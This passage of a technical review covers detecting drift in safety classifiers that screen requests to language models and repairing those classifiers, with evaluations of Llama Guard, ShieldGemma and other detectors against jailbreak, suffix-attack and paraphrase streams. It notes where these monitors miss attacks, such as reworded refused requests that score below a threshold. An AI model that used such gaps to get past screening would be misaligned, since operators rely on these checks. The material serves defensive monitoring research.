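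Methods based on embeddings can detect more kinds of change than the KS test, but many of those changes have little effect on the classifier, because its scores change only when the embeddings move along its weight vector.

### Adding up small changes

A test on the last 100 requests forgets everything earlier, so it can miss a small change that lasts for weeks. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

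*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the new score in standard deviations above the reference mean, and *k* is an allowance that the operator chooses, often 0.5. Before any change, *z*ₜ averages zero, so subtracting *k* tends to pull the total back towards zero. If the average score rises by one standard deviation and *k* is 0.5, the total grows by about 0.5 per request until it crosses the alarm threshold. This total detects only increases. To detect decreases too, the operator runs a second total with the sign of *z*ₜ reversed.

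### False alarms from repeated tests

A drift test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is fine if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it on each new batch of 100 requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten batches and about 99.4% after a hundred. If the operator instead tests the latest 100 requests after every new request, consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 scores, so the tests are not independent and the formula no longer applies. The chance of at least one false alarm still grows with the length of the stream.

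Researchers can avoid the problem by simulating the whole procedure. They run the detector on many streams without a change, record the statistic's highest value in each, and set the threshold near the top of those maxima. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system that monitors decisions by language models, sets its alarm levels so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise an alarm. How often false alarms occur depends on the length of the streams as much as on the percentage. If 5% of 500-request streams raise a false alarm, false alarms come about 10,000 requests apart, or about ten a day for a service with 100,000 daily requests.

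Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control the average number of requests before a false alarm directly. Before each request arrives, their method uses the earlier requests to guess when and how the data changed, and fits a logistic regression that separates the supposed old embeddings from the supposed new ones. The "return" *r*ₜ is this classifier's output on the new request minus its average output on a separate calibration set of unchanged data. The method updates its accumulated wealth with a small bet size λ:

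*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ*r*ₜ)

If the data have not changed, the returns average about zero however the method bets. The wealth then grows by only 1 per request on average, because the formula adds one unit of stake each time. An operator who sets the alarm at a wealth of 10,000 will therefore get false alarms at least 10,000 requests apart on average. If the data have changed and the classifier has learned how they changed, the returns are mostly positive and the wealth grows exponentially.

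The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, because the method estimates the average output. In the experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough. At the same false-alarm level, adaptive detectors raised the alarm sooner than detectors with a fixed direction. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A detector with a fixed direction based on texts about ambiance was slow to detect this change, even though the direction matched it.

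Zhou and colleagues also tested detectors on real clinical notes that an AI system at a hospital drafted in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The detectors that learned from embeddings were among the fastest to detect the update, because it changed the overall structure and length of the notes. These notes are closer to production data than artificial changes are, but results on them don't show how quickly the detectors would catch a change in harmful requests.

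### Eight hundred simulated streams

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) is the most detailed study of drift detection for safety classifiers. It covers two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which Leong fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. None is a linear classifier over fixed embeddings, but the KS test uses only classifier scores, so the same procedure works for LDA.

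Each stream consists of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The first 100 or 200 scores form the reference, and the detector compares them with the scores in a moving window of the same size. Leong set each alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 unchanged streams. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions give 800 runs.

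A run counted as a validated detection if the detector raised its first alarm after the change and stayed silent on a paired stream without a change. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The detector eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, but the other 106 runs didn't count because of false alarms. In 68 of them, the first alarm came before the change, and in 45, the detector raised an alarm on the unchanged stream. These counts include 7 runs in which both happened.

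With a window of 100, validated detections came an average of 39.7 requests after the change. The next table gives the average delay for both window sizes together.

| Change | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages in long benign texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
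| Real jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful prompts with optimised suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Detecting paraphrases took two to three times as long with the guard models as with the small classifiers, but detecting suffixes did not. The delay depends on the combination of classifier and change, so an operator can't rely on a delay measured on someone else's system.

These delays are short because the simulated change is drastic. The stream switches from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so after 40 requests, 40% of a 100-request window is new. Leong therefore says the benchmark tests whether the detector detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. When the new prompts arrived gradually over 200 requests, the delay for paraphrases with DeBERTa rose to 210 requests, and the detector missed the change in one stream in ten.

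Some of the simulated changes also don't match their names. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the benign part. The detector still raised alarms there, which shows that it responds to unfamiliar benign text. Leong calls the jailbreak condition "temporal", but its prompts come from public collections without regard to date, and no stream follows the order in which people wrote the requests.

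False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, although all thresholds came from the same procedure. With only 50 streams, the 97th percentile is a noisy estimate because it depends on the two or three highest maxima. The unchanged test streams reuse prompts that helped set the thresholds, so false-alarm rates could be higher on new prompts.

In a smaller experiment, Leong tested MMD on the classifiers' embeddings. MMD detected all 120 changes in the first full window of new requests. Those windows contained no old requests, so the task was easier than the KS test's. On unchanged data, MMD raised a false alarm in 3 of 30 windows for Llama Guard and in at most 1 of 30 for each of the others.

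The study is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists nineteen corrections. Two of them fix errors in the detector code. After these fixes, Leong reran all 800 streams, and the validated detection rate rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%. In another correction, Leong withdraws the claim that a betting test detects weak changes better than the KS test. The original comparison gave the betting test 500 reference scores but the KS test only 100. When both had 500, the KS test was faster, taking an average of 27.5 requests compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

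In that comparison, when new prompts made up 30% of the stream, the KS test detected 4 of 10 changes with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500, because the larger sample allowed a threshold of 0.187 instead of 0.292. Reference scores take almost no effort to collect, so there is little reason to use only 100.

### Rare harmful requests

A realistic attack or new harm topic would make up a small share of traffic. If a share *p* of requests is new, the KS distance cannot exceed *p*, because the other requests have the same distribution as before. With 4% new requests, the true distance is at most 0.04, which is smaller than the sampling noise in a 100-request window, however long the change lasts.

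Leong simulated this case using scores modelled on those DeBERTa gave to harmless prompts and harmful paraphrases. The table gives the smallest share of new requests at which each method detected drift in at least 80% of streams. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent scores more weight than older ones.

| Method | Smallest share detected | Requests until alarm at that share | Requests until alarm at a 12% share |
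|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 (55% of streams) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At a 4% share, 931 requests contain about 37 harmful ones. Leong tested no share below 4%, so CUSUM may also detect smaller ones. But Leong tested only 20 changed streams for each share and started the detectors at the moment of the change, which an operator would not know.

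The distribution of DeBERTa's scores probably makes CUSUM look better here than it would with LDA. Harmless prompts score near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.087, so a harmful prompt that scores 0.9 lies about ten standard deviations above them. One such prompt adds almost 10 to the CUSUM total, which then takes about 20 harmless requests to fall back when *k* = 0.5.

In the Gaussian example from earlier, harmful scores average only 3 standard deviations above benign ones. If 4% of requests are harmful, the average score rises by 0.12 standard deviations, so the operator would have to lower *k* to about 0.06. By a standard approximation, detection would then take roughly 700 requests at a false-alarm rate similar to Leong's. It would take much longer if the operator kept *k* at 0.5.

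### Mixed benign traffic

Leong's unchanged streams come from a single dataset, but real benign traffic mixes code, creative writing and long conversations. When Leong tested the KS detector on a mixture of five benign sources, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the thresholds on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The mixture was also milder than it would be in practice. Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, and code made up only 2% of the remaining prompts. The experiment covers only one classifier, but its lesson is easy to apply because operators have plenty of real traffic for calibration.

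It is unclear whether mixed traffic raises CUSUM's false-alarm rate. In one run the rate rose to 100%, and in another run of nominally the same experiment it went from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about the effect. Operators therefore have little reason to rely on CUSUM's ability to detect a 4% share until they have measured its false alarms on representative traffic.

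### Reweighting after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt without new labels. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each request a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The method scores a label's implausibility as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to it. It computes this score for the correct label of each request in a calibration set with known labels, then takes roughly the 90th percentile of the scores as a cutoff *q*. For a new request, it accepts every label whose score is at most *q*. If it accepts both labels or neither, the system abstains, and the operator can send the request to a slower check.

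Coverage is the share of requests whose correct label is in the set. If new requests resemble the calibration set, coverage is at least 90%. After a change, this no longer holds, so the method gives each calibration example a weight:

weight = how common such requests are now ÷ how common they were before

If the change is covariate shift and the weights are accurate, the weighted calibration set again represents the traffic, and coverage returns to 90%. Leong estimated the weights, which are density ratios, with a logistic regression that separates old embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

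The weight estimates failed for three of the four classifiers. With only a few hundred examples and embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions, the logistic regression separated old and new requests perfectly. This implied that requests like those in the calibration set no longer occur, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, and the software does not warn the user when this happens.

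Leong tested whether a logistic regression would appear to separate two sets of data without a real change by training it on two random halves of unchanged data. With Text-Moderation embeddings, it reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but an AUROC of only 0.53 on other examples, so most of the apparent separation was overfitting. The same test on DeBERTa embeddings, which have the same number of dimensions, showed no such failure, so the number of dimensions is not the only cause.

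Reducing the embeddings to their first 32 principal components before estimating the weights fixed the problem for the two guard models. On jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The weights failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 components and for both models with 128.

Coverage can rise without the classifier making better decisions. All of Leong's calibration examples are harmless, while all the new prompts count as harmful. If *q* is 0.1, the set includes "harmful" only when the classifier gives a prompt at least a 0.9 probability of harm. Raising *q* to 0.45 lowers this threshold to 0.55, and raising it to 1 puts both labels in every set, which gives perfect coverage but no information. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so it is unclear how much of the gain in coverage came from less informative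 sets.

The change also violates the method's main assumption, because the share of harmful prompts went from zero to 100%. For Llama Guard, the weights after the reduction were so uneven that the 300 calibration examples were equivalent to about 20 equally weighted ones. Leong measured the coverage gain only for jailbreak prompts. Although the results are good evidence that density ratios fail in high dimensions, they only weakly suggest that using 32 dimensions would make the ratios useful in practice.

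### Data changes and lost accuracy

A drift alarm means that the data changed, but the classifier may be performing worse, better or the same. The table compares the KS distance for all traffic with the change in the classifier's performance. It uses the earlier Gaussian example, in which 1% of requests are harmful and the threshold flags 1% of benign ones.

| Change | KS distance | False positive rate | Recall |
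|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Both classes rise by half a standard deviation | 0.20 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Benign scores fall by half a standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.2% | 75% |
| Harmful share rises to 2% | 0.009 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Harmful scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.004 | 1.0% | 37% |
| A new policy permits half of the harmful requests | 0 | 1.4% | 75% |

The second and third changes appear equally serious in the KS test, although one more than triples the false positive rate and the other cuts it by three quarters. The change that halves recall produces a distance of 0.004, which would take more than 100,000 requests to detect. Counting flags would reveal this change sooner, because the count falls from 174 to 136 per 10,000 requests, a drop of about three times the usual random variation. *SHIFT-JEV* includes a monitor of this type, which compares how often each decision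 occurs in the last 50 cases with its usual frequency. At a flag rate of 1.7%, however, 50 requests contain less than one flag on average, so request screening needs a much longer window.

Overall statistics can fail to show changes in a small but dangerous part of the traffic. In *DriftGuard*, which deals with toxic comments, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore track more than changes in the text as a whole. They also monitor the classifier's uncertainty, the share of comments it classifies as toxic, attacks on identity groups, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. They trained on earlier public comments and tested on later ones, and report that the safety-related monitors detected risks that monitoring overall text drift missed.

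In that comparison, the monitor for missed comments uses the correct labels and the one for identity attacks uses human annotations, so the results do not show what an operator could detect without labels. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes in live use. Their system reacts if any of seven measurements exceeds its limit. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 35%.

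### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled requests. Garg and colleagues proposed one in 2022 and proved in the same paper that accuracy cannot be estimated this way without an assumption about the shift. On labelled data from before the change, they find a confidence level that the classifier exceeds as often as it is correct. If it is 93% accurate, they choose the level that 93% of its predictions exceed. The share of new predictions above that level is the estimate of the new accuracy.

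The Gaussian example shows when this method fails. With equally many benign and harmful requests and a threshold of 0, the classifier is 93% accurate. If harmful scores fall by one standard deviation, accuracy drops to 81%, and the estimate is 88%. If they fall by two, accuracy drops to 62%, but the estimate is still 88%. The estimate stays the same because confidence depends only on the distance from zero, and harmful scores are now centred half a standard deviation below zero instead of half a standard deviation above it. The method works when a classifier becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, so it would miss high-confidence errors like those Sahoo and colleagues reported.

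Later methods rely less on a single classifier's confidence. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods based on distribution shift raise false alarms when a shift does not reduce accuracy, and instead uses disagreement between models to detect failures. If two classifiers fit the old data equally well but give different answers to a new request, at least one is wrong. Its method, D3M, provably detects a loss of accuracy under certain assumptions about the change. Disagreement cannot reveal errors the classifiers share, and classifiers trained on the same embeddings and labels will probably share many.

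*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a language model, and uses the human labels to correct for the language model's mistakes. In a test on question answering, stronger language models gave more accurate labels and a tighter bound on the error rate. For request screening, a guard model could label a random sample of traffic, and a small audit with human labels could check the guard model's labels.

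When harmful requests are rare, overall accuracy is also the wrong quantity to estimate, because a classifier that flags nothing would still have high accuracy.

### Finding the affected requests

Once an operator knows that performance has fallen, the next step is to find out for which requests and why. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SHIFT to do this in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*. They give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Accuracy could have dropped sharply for one group of patients even though the overall difference is small.

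SHIFT splits a change in average loss, such as the error rate, into two parts:

new loss − old loss = (*E*₁[*Z*₀] − *E*₀[*Z*₀]) + *E*₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

*Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) are the average losses on requests like *x* under the old and new relations between requests and labels, respectively. *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over old and new requests. The first part is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift.

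Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of programming questions and 1% of other requests. When programming questions grow from 2% to 20% of traffic, the overall error rate rises from 1.2% to 2.8%. This change in the mix of requests is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs if a new policy also permits honest campaign leaflets, which changes their correct label. If these leaflets are 1% of requests and the classifier always flags them, the overall error rate rises only to 3.8%, but the error rate on the leaflets rises from zero to 100%.

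SHIFT therefore tests for covariate shift and concept shift within subgroups. The operator first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter. The method then tests whether covariate shift causes a loss above that limit in any large enough subgroup, and separately tests the same for concept shift. If either does, a second round of tests looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. The operator might then collect more examples of the programming questions, but has to correct the old labels for the leaflets.

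Old labels and new unlabelled requests are in principle enough to estimate the covariate part, because *Z*₀ depends only on the old labels. Estimating the concept part requires labels for new requests. SHIFT also describes the affected subgroup with simple rules about the input variables. A rule about a single embedding coordinate would not be useful, so an operator using SHIFT to screen requests would have to supply readable variables, such as topic, language, length and the product through which the request arrived.

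## Recalibrating and retraining the classifier

If only the threshold is wrong, an operator can fix it without changing the weights. Other changes require new labels, and a new policy makes some of the old labels wrong. The table lists the repairs roughly in order of how many new labels they need.

| Repair | What the operator needs | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Recent benign scores | A false positive rate that has moved |
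| Correct the harmful share | The flag rate, and the current recall and false positive rate | Probabilities after prevalence shift |
| Map new embeddings to old ones | Texts embedded by both models | Embedding-model change |
| Re-embed old texts and refit | Stored texts with their labels | Embedding-model change |
| Reweight old examples | Old labels, and each example's topic or source | Covariate shift among known topics |
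| Refit slope and intercept | A new labelled sample of both classes | Probabilities, if the log-odds are still linear in the score |
| Update means and covariance | A steady supply of new labels | Classes that keep moving |
| Relabel and refit | Labels under the new policy | Concept shift |

### Resetting the threshold

Recomputing the threshold from a sample of recent benign requests corrects the false positive rate after any change in benign scores, whether the cause is a new programming assistant or an updated language model. It can't separate classes that have moved closer together.

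A false positive rate of 1%, estimated from *n* benign requests, has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ *n*). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so estimating the rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 benign requests. With 1,000 requests, the threshold for a 1% rate is the tenth-highest score, and the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

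The operator needs to label only a few of these requests. They can sort 10,000 recent requests by score and label them from the top down until they have found 1% of the benign ones. In the Gaussian example, where 1% of requests are harmful, this takes about 174 labels, 99 of them benign. The threshold depends only on how many benign requests score above it, so the operator doesn't need to know which of the remaining requests are harmful.

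Skipping the labels and flagging the top 1% of all traffic is riskier. In the same example, the false positive rate would be 0.4% and recall 63%, because harmful requests take up much of the top 1%. If the harmful share rises to 5%, the threshold rises too, and recall falls to 20%. Shire and Kim tested a similar method, which resets the threshold after a model update so that it flags the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. When the harmful share also rose from 1% to 5%, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

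After a model update, the operator can reset the threshold by rescoring stored benign prompts, since only their vectors have changed. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine test cases, and the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in each. In their worst case, the update had raised the false positive rate at the old threshold from 1% to 15% and recall from 40% to 79%. Resetting the threshold lowered recall to 35%, so the update had made the probe slightly worse at a fixed false positive rate.

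Stored prompts can also show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim counted how many stored prompts reached the old threshold after the update. Across many layers, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified only 2%. The count also correctly ruled out 89% of the other cases. But if users' requests have also changed, stored prompts no longer represent the traffic, and the operator needs recent ones.

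### Correcting the harmful share

If recall and the false positive rate have not changed, the operator can calculate the share of harmful requests from the flag rate:

harmful share = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the Gaussian example, the classifier flags 1.74% of requests, so the harmful share is (1.74 − 1) ÷ (75 − 1) = 1%. The operator then adds the change in log prior odds to every score.

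The formula converts every change in the flag rate into a change in the estimated harmful share. Suppose programming questions raise the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4% and the operator doesn't notice. The flag rate rises to 4.1%, and the formula gives a harmful share of 4.2%, although the true share is still 1%. If benign scores instead fall by half a standard deviation, the formula gives about zero.

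Correcting the scores with the wrong share of harmful requests makes the probabilities worse. After the rise in false positives, a request at the threshold has a 4% chance of being harmful, but the estimate is 11% with the old share and 34% after the correction. The operator should therefore label a few dozen flagged requests before using the formula. If 43% of flags used to be correct and only 18% are now, a rise in the harmful share can't be the explanation, because it would have increased the percentage of correct flags.

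### Refitting the slope and intercept

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the old score as its only input, which gives the slope and intercept of a straight-line correction to that score. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists it among the classical recalibration methods, which correct probabilities without changing the classifier. Platt scaling can correct the overconfidence that arises when noise widens both classes or when their means move closer together. The labels used to fit it should come from current traffic, because a correction fitted to old data can make calibration worse, as it did on one of Luo and colleagues' test sets.

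The slope and intercept are hard to estimate precisely because harmful requests are rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains about 10 harmful ones. In the Gaussian example, this gives the slope a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to reliably distinguish a correct slope of 1 from one of 0.67. The operator can find more harmful requests by labeling more high-scoring ones, but then has to weight each example by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Otherwise the intercept will reflect the share of harmful requests in the sample instead of the share in the traffic.

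Platt scaling also gives the same probability to every request with the same score. If programming questions with a score of 2.5 are almost always harmless and other requests with that score are often harmful, no slope and intercept can make the probability correct for both groups.

### Repairs after an embedding-model change

The most direct repair is to embed the stored training texts with the new model and refit the classifier. The old labels are still valid, so the operator needs no new ones, but must have kept the original texts because the old vectors cannot be re-embedded.

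An operator without the old training texts can run both models on the same new texts for a while before the switch, then fit a matrix *A* and a constant vector *c* so that

old embedding ≈ *A* × new embedding + *c*

The old classifier then scores the mapped embeddings. This adds no computation per request, because the operator can multiply the old weights by *A* once and use the result as the new weights.

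One way to fit the map is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in *A*. With the same penalty for every coordinate, this is equivalent to training the new weights to match the old scores, so the new classifier also learns the old one's mistakes. Orthogonal Procrustes instead allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances.

Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 probes in one group that had become unreliable after an update. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the AUROC it had lost or ended above 0.70, so this result doesn't show that the old threshold worked again. In Shire and Kim's tests, the old threshold gave a false positive rate that was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes. The problem with ridge might arise because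 regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, but Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. An operator who maps the embeddings should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

A simpler repair is to recalculate the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardise each coordinate. This worked fairly well when Shire and Kim recalculated them from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, with false positive rates between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target. With traffic that was 99% benign, the rates were 5 to 24 times the target. The probe's original mean lay halfway between the classes, so replacing it with a mean close to the benign class made every request look more harmful.

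### Reweighting old examples

When the mix of topics changes, the old labels are still correct, but the old examples no longer match the proportions in current traffic. If programming questions grow from 2% to 20% of benign traffic, the operator can give each old programming example a weight of 10 and every other benign example a weight of 0.82, then refit the classifier. Weighting by topic avoids estimating density ratios from embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, a method that failed for three of the four classifiers in Leong's experiments with conformal prediction.

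Reweighting makes the classifier rely heavily on a few examples. If 20 of 1,000 benign training examples are about programming and reweighting raises their share to 20%, the weighted set is only as informative as about 377 equally weighted examples. Reweighting also can't supply examples of a new scam if the old data contain none. After a policy change, the operator has to relabel the affected examples because reweighting doesn't change their labels.

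As the tests on unseen datasets showed, a classifier can learn to recognise a text's source instead of harm. Its performance then drops when the share of harmful requests within each source changes. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, tested a method called backdoor adjustment that reduces this effect. They added the source *z* as an extra input to logistic regression, so that the weights on the embedding no longer had to account for differences between sources. To classify a text, they averaged the predictions over all sources:

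P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z*)

The classifier therefore needs the source of each training text but not of new ones.

They tested the method on two hate-speech datasets and on notes from two hospitals, where the task was to find signs of drug abuse. They kept the overall share of positive examples fixed, varied how many came from each source, and measured how steeply performance changed with the split. When 20% of the hospital notes were positive, the adjustment reduced this slope from 0.035 to 0.005 with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a text encoder. With embeddings from Llama 2, the difference was small.

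This evidence is older and mostly from medicine, but the problem is common in request screening. The method needs both harmful and benign examples from each source. Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only harmful or only benign examples, so the adjustment cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of harm within those datasets.

### Updating the means and covariance

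If requests keep changing, an operator can update the LDA model a little with each new labelled request. For a request *x* of class *k*, the operator calculates δ = *x* − *m*ₖ and then updates the class mean and the shared covariance matrix:

new *m*ₖ = *m*ₖ + (1 − λ)δ

new *S* = λ(*S* + (1 − λ)δδᵀ)

The operator then recalculates the classifier's weights from the new means and matrix. The forgetting factor λ, a number just below 1, determines how quickly old examples lose influence. Each new example enters the class mean with a weight of 1 − λ, and that weight is multiplied by λ with each later example.

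A small λ makes the estimates noisy, and a large λ makes them slow to follow changes. The table shows this tradeoff for a class mean that moves half a standard deviation along one direction over 1,000 labelled examples of that class. Noise is the standard error of the estimated mean, and lag is how far the estimate trails the true mean. Both are in standard deviations.

| λ | Equivalent number of equally weighted examples | Noise | Lag |
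|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

For this rate of change, λ = 0.99 is the best choice in one direction, but an embedding with 384 coordinates has noise in 384 directions. In the Gaussian example, with a known covariance matrix and no change in the requests, updating both means with λ = 0.99 would lower recall at a 1% false positive rate from 75% to about 57%, while λ = 0.999 would lower it to about 73%.

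The covariance matrix needs a still larger λ, plus shrinkage, because it has far more entries than the means. Labels are another constraint, because if 1% of requests are harmful, collecting 200 harmful examples requires labeling about 20,000 randomly chosen requests. It therefore makes sense to reset the threshold often and update the means and covariance much more slowly. These numbers come from theory, and the retraining experiments below used other kinds of classifier.

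### Where the labels come from

Reviewers usually look at flagged requests first, since most of the detected harm is there. If they review only those, the classifier's own decisions determine which requests get a label, a problem known as selective labels. The operator can then measure precision but not recall.

Labeling only flagged requests also distorts retraining. In the Gaussian example, the average benign score is −4.5 over all requests but 3.5 among flagged ones, so an LDA classifier fitted only to flagged requests would badly misplace the benign class. Logistic regression should be less affected, because selecting requests by score doesn't change the probability of harm for any given embedding. But it would still have to extrapolate below the threshold, where it has no examples. A new scam that scores below the threshold would never enter the training data.

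Random audits of unflagged requests avoid this bias but find few harmful requests. Of the 9,826 unflagged requests in every 10,000, about 25 are harmful, so an audit of 1,000 would find two or three on average and none about 8% of the time. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more harmful requests for the same number of labels. Between scores of 0 and 2.48, about 1 request in 32 is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,400 below 0. The operator still has to sample some low-scoring requests, because users who reword refused requests can push their scores far below the threshold. As with Platt scaling, the operator has to weight each label by 1 divided by the probability that the request was selected.

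Active selection chooses the requests whose labels are likely to improve the classifier most, such as those near the threshold or those on which two classifiers disagree. This sample is useful for training but doesn't represent the traffic, so the operator should keep a separate random sample for measuring performance.

A larger model can label far more requests than people can, but when harm is rare, most of its "harmful" labels can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 requests were plainly harmful, Llama Guard would correctly label 97 of them "harmful" and wrongly give 297 other requests the same label, at its error rates in Fomin's experiment. People could check all 394, which is much less work than labelling all 10,000. But Llama Guard missed most jailbreaks in that experiment, and checking only the requests it labelled "harmful" wouldn't reveal the ones it missed.

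*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) labels prompts by their effect on a language model instead of their wording. If a prompt leads to a harmful response, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others and counts the kinds of harmful answer that result. It labels the prompt a jailbreak if there are at least five. This method identified 96% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, with a false positive rate of 1%. However, it works only for jailbreaks that people can reuse with different questions, and it needs a response to examine.

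### Retraining on a schedule

Piet and colleagues also compared retraining schedules, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and then either left it alone or retrained it every week on all the data so far. The weekly retraining used either correct labels or the classifier's own predictions (self-labels). The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

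| Training | Llama 3B, all weights | TinyLlama, all weights | Llama 3B, only a classification head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Weekly, self-labels | 99.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

The last column is the most relevant to linear classifiers over embeddings, because only the small classifier on top of the language model is retrained. With correct labels, this worked as well as retraining the whole model. With self-labels, it did 0.8 points worse than no retraining. That difference comes from a single run and could be chance, but self-labels clearly gave none of the benefit of correct labels. With self-labels, a missed jailbreak enters the next training set as a benign example, so retraining can reinforce the mistake.

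With correct labels, the retraining schedule hardly mattered. When Piet and colleagues trained the full Llama model on only one week of initial data, recall at a 0.3% false positive rate was 99.8% with weekly or monthly retraining and 99.6% with retraining every two months. With self-labels, recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining, and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. With self-labels, retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data did worse than retraining on all of it.

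The changes in this dataset were gradual, partly because of how Piet and colleagues built it. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by inserting different harmful questions into 76 templates from a website. They chose templates according to users' votes over time, so the same ones came back week after week. On two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset, the self-trained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful responses. The benign prompts came from a different source than the jailbreaks, which could make all the recall figures too high.

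To study which examples to use for retraining, Xin and colleagues updated a toxicity classifier with either 800 random comments, half of them toxic, or 800 hard cases, mainly toxic comments the classifier had scored low and harmless ones it had scored high. They trained small matrices added to a language model, so their classifier isn't a linear classifier over fixed embeddings. The false positive rates below are calculated from their figures for accuracy and missed toxic comments.

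| Update | Recall, later comments | False positive rate | Recall, new dataset | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 22% | 71.1% | 63% |
| Random examples | 85.0% | 19% | 81.7% | 59% |
| Hard cases | 87.8% | 21% | 85.2% | 71% |

The table doesn't establish their conclusion that hard cases work better than random ones. On the new dataset, hard cases raised recall by 3.5 points over random examples, but they also raised the false positive rate by about 12 points. The figures also imply that the test data for the random update contained a smaller share of toxic comments, 33% instead of 50% for later comments and 43% instead of 55% for the new dataset. Either the methods were tested on different data or some of the figures are wrong.

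A new threshold explains part of the improvement. Xin and colleagues reset the threshold after each update, aiming for 85% recall, but kept the old threshold for the classifier without an update. By the bell-curve formula, the old classifier could also have reached 85% recall on the new dataset with a new threshold, at a false positive rate of about 80%. Retraining on hard cases lowered that rate to 71%, a real improvement, but smaller than it appears from the rise in recall from 71% to 85%. Choosing the hard cases required correct labels for the whole pool, so the method only saved training time.

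Other work suggests that operators may not need to retrain on a fixed schedule. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only after a drift alarm worked about as well as retraining at every interval, and both worked better on average than never retraining. That study covered malware, where the features and the causes of change differ from those for harmful requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a guard model on successive waves of new jailbreaks, and the model reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps. After every step, it also retested the model on familiar prompts to check that the model still classified them correctly, which takes little work with a linear classifier.

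### Users who steer the retraining data

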